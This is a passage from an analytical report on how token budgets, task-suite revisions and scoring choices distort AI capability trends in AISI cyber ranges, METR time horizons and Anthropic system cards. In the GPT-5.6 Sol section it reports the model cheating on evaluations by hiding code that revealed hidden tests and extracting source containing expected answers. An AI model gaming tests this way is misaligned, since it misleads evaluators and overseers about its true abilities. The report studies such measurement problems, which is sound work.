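with a between about 0.7 and 1.0 for these tasks and a set of METR's software tasks. If a is 1, a task that takes an expert ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. A small budget therefore stops models on the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that determine whether a model has a long horizon.

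AISI calculated horizons at several token budgets, counting a success only if the model achieved it within the budget. For example, a solution found after eight million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million and a success at 50 million. Between those two budgets, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the leading models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

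The 14-hour figure is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, so AISI had to extend the fitted curve beyond its data. It also depends partly on the strength of the penalty in AISI's penalised fit, which gives a finite estimate even when a model hardly ever fails. The 2-hour figure probably describes the fitted trend rather than the best model, because Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens.

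The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Every model within each trend has the same budget. The trends differ because newer models gain more from the same increase in budget.

The published doubling time of 4.7 months and the 60% figure cover different models, so dividing the first by 1.6 does not give the horizon's doubling time at the larger budget. The 4.7 months comes from models released between late 2024 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The 60% comes from a later period, when progress at 2.5 million tokens may already have been faster than one doubling every 4.7 months. If it was, the doubling time at 50 million tokens would be shorter than the 2.9 months that the division gives.

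The smaller budget is still useful for comparing new models with older ones that AISI never ran with a larger budget. The larger budget is more realistic for judging what an attacker could do. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing costs more than attacking because AISI has to repeat each task. At $10 per run, five attempts at 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for each model.

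AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. A developer who tested only at the smaller budget could conclude that the model was well below a capability threshold it had already crossed.

### Irregular's tests with a turn limit

AISI ran its first large-budget tests in parallel with Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. Each used some of its own private tasks and tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

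Both testers found that larger token budgets raised success rates, and that newer models kept improving for longer than older ones as the budgets grew. AISI had previously seen little benefit from larger budgets, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. The two testers used different tasks, so the effect is unlikely to come from a quirk in AISI's suite.

AISI says it can't precisely separate how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness. AISI used compaction and Irregular used a similar method. Without these methods, the models might have gained much less from the same number of tokens. But the older models used the same type of harness and gained less, so the difference between generations probably comes from the models.

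An average run cost Irregular less than $1 on easy tasks and $20 on most hard ones, though a few approached $100. To decide when a larger budget is worthwhile, the company proposed dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts succeed, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

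The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants many solutions at a low price. It may be too small to find the hardest task a model can solve, which matters more for a capability threshold.

### How a change of budget can look like a year of progress

AISI's figures make it possible to calculate how misleading a trend would be if a tester changed the budget partway through. Suppose the tester measures a model at 2.5 million tokens and gets a horizon of 2 hours, then repeats the test at 50 million and gets 14. The number of doublings is

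log₂(14/2) ≈ 2.8.

At 4.7 months per doubling, that looks like 13 months of progress, although the model hasn't changed. For the single model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, the increase is 2.6 doublings, or 12 months at the same rate.

The token budget can have an even larger effect on a doubling time. The table below compares two models released six months apart. The newer model's two horizons are AISI's figures for the leading models. The older model's horizons are invented, chosen to make the trend 60% steeper at the larger budget.

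| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | 4.6 hours |
| Newer model | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Doubling time at this budget | 6 months | 3.8 months |

If the tester gives the older model the smaller budget and the newer model the larger one, the horizon appears to grow from 1 hour to 14 hours in six months. That is 3.8 doublings, or one every 1.6 months, which is more than twice the rate measured when both models get the same budget.

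A tester who switches to a larger budget can avoid this by running at least one model at both budgets. Rerunning several generations of models is better, because the newer model in this example gains a factor of 7 from the larger budget and the older one only 4.6.

### Progress in The Last Ones at a fixed budget

Models have improved a great deal on the cyber ranges even without larger token budgets. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Both models had the same budget, so a larger budget can't explain this almost sixfold rise in 18 months.

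Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens added to this, increasing the number of completed steps by up to 59%. The person running the test needed no special technical skill to get this gain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps with 100 million tokens.

Comparing GPT-4o's 1.7 steps at 10 million tokens with Opus 4.6's 16 at 100 million would therefore mix the effects of changing the model and raising the budget. Of the 14.3-step rise, 8.1 steps come from switching to Opus 4.6 at 10 million tokens, and 6.2 come from then raising its budget to 100 million. Calculating the split with the budget raised first would require GPT-4o's score at 100 million tokens, but AISI stopped that model at 10 million. GPT-4o had completed so few steps by then that the larger budget would probably have helped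 it much less than it helped Opus 4.6.

AISI's chart of these results plots steps against tokens. The lines for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stop at 10 million tokens, while those for the newer models continue to 100 million, so a reader who compares only the right-hand ends of the lines would be comparing different budgets. The number of runs also changes for some models. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so the second part of its line is less certain.

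Steps are also an uneven measure of progress. In the best run that Folkerts and colleagues report, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. They estimate that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and about 8 hours for the last ten. A model that completes twice as many steps as another may therefore have done much more than twice as much work.

AISI's later posts raise the human-time estimate for the same 32 steps to about 20 hours. If AISI used the range to calculate a time horizon, this revision alone would lengthen that horizon by half a doubling, equal to about two and a half months of growth at the published rate.

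Completing the whole range requires both a strong model and a large token budget. AISI found that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, 12 times the limit used for the published trend. With a 10-million-token limit, every model would have failed to finish, so the test couldn't have shown which ones could complete the attack with more tokens.

The two kinds of test can also give different estimates of how far one group of models is behind another. AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. On the short tasks, it performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, four months earlier. On the ranges, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, seven months earlier. Both estimates are valid, but someone who compared an old gap from the ranges with a new one from the short tasks could conclude that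 open models were catching up when only the test had changed.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 at the same 100-million-token limit. It did not complete Cooling Tower.

Mythos Preview did better in AISI's later results, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic had supplied a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, so the improvement came at least partly from the model. A reader who knew only the model's name could wrongly attribute all of the improvement to a better harness or a larger token budget.

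Chance may have contributed too. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate on The Last Ones, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of an improvement, since no model had completed it before.

The figures for GPT-5.5 also changed slightly. The Decoder reported two completions of The Last Ones in ten attempts, while AISI later reported three. With only ten attempts, each success changes the completion rate by 10 percentage points.

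McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so their results can't be combined with AISI's April figures to show what a larger budget adds, even though the model name is the same. On The Last Ones, they found that the newer checkpoint's progress levelled off before 100 million tokens because it was already completing most of the steps. In AISI's tests, the earlier checkpoint was still improving at that limit.

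### Zero Energy

AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

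These results would have been much weaker with the budgets AISI uses for its short tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so at least six of its 12 runs used more than 50 million. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens, the completion rate would have fallen from 100% to 50% or lower, unless the model had used fewer tokens under the tighter limit.

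A set-up error, by contrast, made the range easier than AISI had designed, because it gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended. If all three models started from the same position, the error doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. But it makes the result weaker evidence that the Astra models could get into such a network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

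The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that progress since April 2026 has been "striking", with no evidence that the acceleration will slow. Results on the Zero Energy range support the first claim better than the second. AISI spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. But one model scored 0% and two scored 100%, so the results show a sharp rise in ability between them without showing how fast ability is doubling.

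## METR's time horizons: a new task suite and a faster trend

METR's time horizons express benchmark results as hours of human work, which makes them easy to quote and extrapolate. In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and the software it runs them on. Its estimate of how quickly time horizons have doubled since 2023 then fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates cover mostly the same models.

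### From success rates to a horizon

METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If nobody tried or finished the task, a researcher estimates the length. A March 2026 post by METR gives the formula for the curve fitted to each model's results, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. METR picks the values of h and β that make the model's actual results most likely. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

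Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts and recalculates the horizon. In a post for METR, one of the original study's main authors wrote that the error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction. The author had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

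### What changed in January 2026

The error bars had grown because the newest models could do most of METR's tasks. To fix this, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It removed or revised tasks mainly because they had confusing instructions, scoring errors or ways to pass without doing the work.

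METR also replaced Vivaria, its own test software, with Inspect, an open-source system from AISI. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The table shows the 50% horizons for six of them.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
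| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, so the trend became steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

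A time horizon that doubles every 165 days becomes 4.6 times as long in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days becomes 6.9 times as long.

The trend depends on the ratios between horizons, so the lower scores for old models affected it more than the table of horizons suggests. The two-minute drop in the first GPT-4's horizon added 0.63 doublings to the growth between it and Claude Opus 4.5, while the half-hour rise in Opus 4.5's horizon added only 0.15. Together, the two changes increased the growth from 5.7 doublings to 6.5.

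The unchanged figure of 196 days is only weak evidence that the revision made no difference to the long-run trend, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and so used their old horizons in both calculations.

Mixing horizons from the old and new suites can also exaggerate the progress between two models. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.1 on the old suite and 1.5 on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's horizon on the old suite with Opus 4.5's on the new one would give a factor of 2.3.

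### Faster progress or different tasks?

Some commentators took the revised trend as confirmation that AI progress had sped up. METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on the new suite strengthened that impression. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the reaction to METR's latest results as a shift "from feverish to panicked". In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that her forecasts from January 14 already felt much too conservative.

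The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) was more cautious. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, he pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

METR attributed the changed horizons mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It still considered the new suite better overall. If METR is right, the old suite made growth since 2023 look slower than it was, and 131 days is the more accurate figure.

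The new doubling time lies just inside the old estimate's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warned that this is not very reassuring, because the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Since 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one, though some were revised, the two estimates should have been closer together than the interval suggests. METR also used slightly different sets of models for the two trends, which may explain part of the gap.

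### When would models reach a working month?

A small change in the doubling time can move a forecast by many months. Suppose someone wants to know when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, the number of doublings is

log₂(167 × 60 / 320) ≈ 5.

The table counts from that model's release in November 2025.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
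|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, both suites | 196 days | 970 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 820 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 540 days | May 2027 |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The new suite brings the forecast date forward by 170 days on the trend since 2023 and by 100 days on the trend since 2024. The choice of starting year matters more, since fitting the trend from 2024 instead of 2023 brings the date forward by 280 days on the old suite and 210 on the new one. Replacing the old 165-day doubling time with the new 89-day one would bring the date forward by more than a year, but most of that change would come from dropping the 2023 models.

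The starting horizon is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, reaching a working month would take about 500 days from a true horizon of 729 minutes and 770 days from one of 170 minutes.

### Did the software change the horizons?

To find out how much the switch to Inspect had contributed, METR compared the two systems on the old tasks.

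| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

Across individual tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. This could affect the measured trend, because GPT-4o is the oldest model in the table. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times in Vivaria and 5.5 times in Inspect.

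On the new tasks, the difference nearly disappeared. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. These results support METR's view that the software explains only a small part of the change, although METR tested only three models this way.

Another concern was that METR's plain harnesses might hold models back compared with the products programmers use. In February 2026, METR compared its harnesses with Claude Code and Codex. METR's ReAct harness is a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. In its Triframe harness, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals to choose which action to take.

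Neither commercial harness was clearly better than the one METR compared it with. METR recalculated the horizons on many random samples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly the 50% expected if the harnesses performed equally well. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of them. Earlier, smaller trials with other models had not shown major improvements either.

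METR also checked whether the budget of 8 million tokens had limited Claude Code's performance. Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving as it approached that limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, but the horizon barely changed. AISI's cyber horizons grew several times longer with a larger budget, but AISI had started from only 2.5 million tokens.

These tests can't rule out moderate differences. METR said its versions of the two products were still rough, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering more help, though there was no user to reply. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might also have done better. METR doubted that it would have more than doubled the horizon, but a doubling equals 131 days of growth on the new trend.

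### A correction in March

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the mistake lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. The correction shortened recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, or 42 days of growth at 131 days per doubling. If it applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5 and not at all to the first GPT-4, it would slow the growth between them by about 5%, so the correction is much too small to cancel the effect of the new tasks.

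But the curve has other weaknesses that mainly affect the newest models. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves gave recent models horizons up to 35% shorter.

The choice of tasks mattered even more for Opus 4.6. Its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. Most of the difference came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR suspected that the horizon fell simply because a few tasks can affect it so much.

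Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. METR calculated that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the longest tasks in a suite are probably shorter than METR estimated, and the longest tasks largely determine the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considered the method very uncertain. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

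### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, the scoring rule could change a model's time horizon more than the new task suite had. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in ReAct. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

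| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

All three horizons come from the same runs. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of growth at one doubling every 131 days. Sol's horizon was already longer than a working month if cheating counts as success, but almost four doublings short of one if cheating counts as failure.

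Counting cheating as success overstates what Sol could do within the rules, but counting it as failure may understate Sol's ability. Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on benchmark scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Since METR used the trend to interpret Sol's results, those results aren't independent evidence for the trend.

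### How much of the acceleration survives

The old suite already showed faster growth in recent years. On that suite, time horizons doubled 1.9 times a year over the long run, compared with 2.2 times a year since 2023 and 3.4 since 2024. The new suite raised the recent figures to 2.8 and 4.1. Just over a third of the apparent acceleration since 2023, and about two thirds of that since 2024, was therefore visible before the revision.

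Data from the old tasks could not establish that growth had sped up since 2023, because the confidence interval for the doubling time, 129 to 211 days, includes the long-run figure of 196 days. The interval from the new tasks, 107 to 161 days, excludes it. The stronger statistical evidence for a speedup therefore depends on accepting the new tasks as the better measure.

By a rough calculation, the doubts about recent horizons could add 25 days to the doubling time. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the new suite, and Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had one of 12 hours, which works out to one doubling every 139 days. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR uses only private tasks and corrects for errors in their lengths. The doubling time would then be 164 days, almost the same as on the old suite but still shorter than 196 days.

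ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also found the trend more reliable than the individual horizons. This independent analysis allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people's failed attempts. Counting those failures lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time depends on the ratio of one horizon to another, so an error that affects all models equally cancels out.

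An error that grows with task length does not cancel out. If METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two, the newest models' horizons could be up to one doubling too long, while GPT-4's would hardly change. METR's own staff have raised this as a possible explanation for the acceleration in 2025, and people have completed only a few of the longest tasks under timed conditions. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they were.

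The fast growth since 2024 may also partly reflect models crossing the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified. Horizons doubled about every 80 days between GPT-4o in May 2024, at about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at about an hour. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, beyond the easy range, they doubled about every 113 days.

Other measures support at least some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several metrics around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress might not have sped up on work that is hard to check automatically. The most defensible estimate from METR's data is a doubling time of roughly 130 to 165 days since 2023. The 89-day figure covers a shorter period and depends more on uncertain recent horizons.

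On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, it published a larger update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take people about one working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it offers a rough test of the January trends. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days predicts a horizon of 24 hours by Astra's release in September 2026, and a doubling time of 89 days predicts 48 hours. Forty hours is closer to the faster trend,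 but METR had changed the tasks again, so some of the growth may have come from the new suite. Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

Models did poorly on the new judgement tasks. METR asked them to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data on its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. That comparison involves different tasks and a different success rule, so it doesn't refute METR's trend, but it is a reason not to apply the trend's doubling time to everyday research.

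## Cyber and AI research scores in developers' own safety reports

AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. They publish much of the evidence in a system card, a report released with the model. Anthropic has repeated some cyber and AI research tests in its cards since early 2025, but has changed the number of tasks and attempts.

### Cybench from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview

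Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four hacking competitions. As in AISI's short cyber tasks, the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic counted 34 Cybench challenges and reported how many the model solved at least once, without stating how many attempts it had. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic counted 39 challenges and allowed 30 attempts. Anthropic's 2025 blog post *Building AI for cyber defenders* used 37 challenges and ten attempts. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again used 37 challenges but reported the average success rate of a single attempt, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of challenges fell to 35 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Cybench*, a page of notes on that model's card.

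| Model | Reported in | Tasks counted | Attempts | Score | Like for like with the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | 34 | not stated | 41% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | 34 | not stated | 44% | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Claude 4 card | 39 | 30 | 56% each | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2025 post | 37 | 10 | 35.9% | No |
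| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 post | 37 | 10 | 76.5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 card | 37 | 1 | 60% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 card | 37 | 1 | 79% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 card | 37 | 1 | 93% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 card | 37 | 1 | 90% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview card | 35 | 1 | 89% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview card | 35 | 1 | 96% | Yes |
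| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview card | 35 | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview card | 35 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the numbers of tasks and attempts matched. The cyber chapters of the cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 give no token budget or time limit, so readers have to assume that Anthropic kept these the same.

Read in order, the scores understate some of the progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% in its own card with several attempts at each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% in the Opus 4.6 card with one attempt, a rise of 16 points. When both had ten attempts at the same 37 tasks, the rise was 40.6 points. Opus 4 needed 30 attempts to reach 56%, while Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly more with one.

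The number of attempts also made a large difference on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known weaknesses in real software. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with one attempt and a $2 limit per task, and 66.7% with 30 attempts and no cost limit. The 30 attempts cost about $45 per task, or $1.50 each. Because that average is below the $2 limit, most of the gain probably came from more attempts rather than longer ones.

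### Three models whose Cybench scores rose between cards

Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 all scored higher in the Mythos Preview card than in the earlier cards, partly because the number of tasks fell from 37 to 35. If all 35 tasks come from the earlier 37, dropping two could have multiplied each old score by at most 37/35.

| Model | Score on 37 tasks | Highest possible score after dropping two | Reported score on 35 tasks |
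|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 98% | 100% |

The shorter list could explain nearly all of the rise for Sonnet 4.6 but at most half of it for Opus 4.5. Chance probably doesn't explain the rest of Opus 4.5's rise, because with 30 trials on each of 37 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is at most about 1.2 points.

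The thinking set-up probably changed too. *Section 3*, another page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic ran its cyber tests with thinking mode off but gave the models a tool for reasoning between steps. The cyber chapter of the Opus 4.6 card doesn't give the thinking setting, so it is unclear whether this was new.

Mythos Preview's score of 100% is 21 points above Opus 4.5's 79%, but the like-for-like rise is 11 points. The other 10 points came from changed test conditions. The 11-point rise may understate the improvement, because Mythos Preview could not score above 100%.

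Anthropic has since turned to harder tests. In its September 2026 summary of the cyber results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it highlighted benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether models can turn software weaknesses into working attacks.

### Thresholds and shrinking task lists

Anthropic also runs its own capture-the-flag challenges, and the number of tasks it counts has changed without explanation. In the pwn category, which involves attacking software on a remote server, Opus 4 solved five of nine challenges (56%). Opus 4.6 also solved five, but its score was calculated out of seven (71%), although its system card still describes the category as having nine challenges.

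Most of the wider improvement remains after allowing for this problem. Across the web, cryptography, pwn and reverse-engineering categories, Opus 4 solved 29 of 54 challenges (54%) and Opus 4.6 solved 40 of 44 (91%), with 30 attempts in both cases. If the 44 challenges all come from the earlier 54, Opus 4.6 would have scored 74% on the full set even if it had failed the other ten, so at least 20 of the 37 percentage points of improvement would remain.

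A much smaller change in a task list could have moved a model across a threshold. To test whether models can do 2–8 hours of an entry-level engineer's work, Anthropic uses the SWE-bench Verified tasks that are expected to take more than an hour. A model crosses the threshold if it solves more than half of them on average. Anthropic counted 42 valid tasks in 2025 and 45 in the 2026 cards.

| Model | Average number solved | Tasks counted | Score |
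|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.65 | 42 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 | 42 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 | 45 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 | 45 | 48% |

If the 45 tasks are the original 42 plus three more, Opus 4.6 scored between 43% and 50.6% on the original 42. The lower score assumes it always solved the three new tasks, and the higher score (21.24 of 42) assumes it always failed them. Sonnet 4.6 would have scored between 45% and 52%. Both ranges include the 2025 threshold, and the cards don't give results for individual tasks, so readers can't tell whether either model crossed it.

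In this case, crossing the threshold would have changed little, because Anthropic had already adopted the stronger security it requires and had begun testing for the next threshold.

### How much faster can a model make training code?

In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. An expert's version runs about four times as fast as the original. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to achieve that speedup.

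Anthropic reports a speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. This rise of about 17-fold in less than a year reflects better models alone only if the harness, the time limit and the method of combining results from several runs stayed the same.

In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic plotted the highest speed-up reached during each trial, because models often broke a working version later. In the Claude 4 card, it reported an "average best speedup", apparently the average of these highest values across trials. Anthropic used the same term for Sonnet 4.6, but for Opus 4.6 it reported a speed-up without stating whether it was an average or the best of all trials.

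| Model | Speed-up | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.9 times | Average best |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0 times | Average best |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 times | Average best |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 times | Not stated |

Reporting a model's best run instead of its average can make a big difference. One run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached more than 7 times the original speed. According to the Claude 4 card, that model generally did better than Sonnet 4 and worse than Opus 4, so its average was probably between 1.9 and 3.0 times the original speed, less than half of its best run.

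Anthropic says it ran 30 trials of its AI research tests and reported the highest score for most of the tests, so Opus 4.6's score of 34 may be the best of all its trials. If so, its average might be no higher than Sonnet 4.6's 16.5. But Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.6 on this task, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

The same question affects the 17-fold rise. If Mythos Preview's 52 is also an average best, it can be compared with Opus 4's 3.0. If it is the best of all trials, it should be compared with Opus 4's best trial, which exceeded 4, and the rise would be less than 13-fold. That is still a large improvement, and the choice between best and average can't explain most of it.

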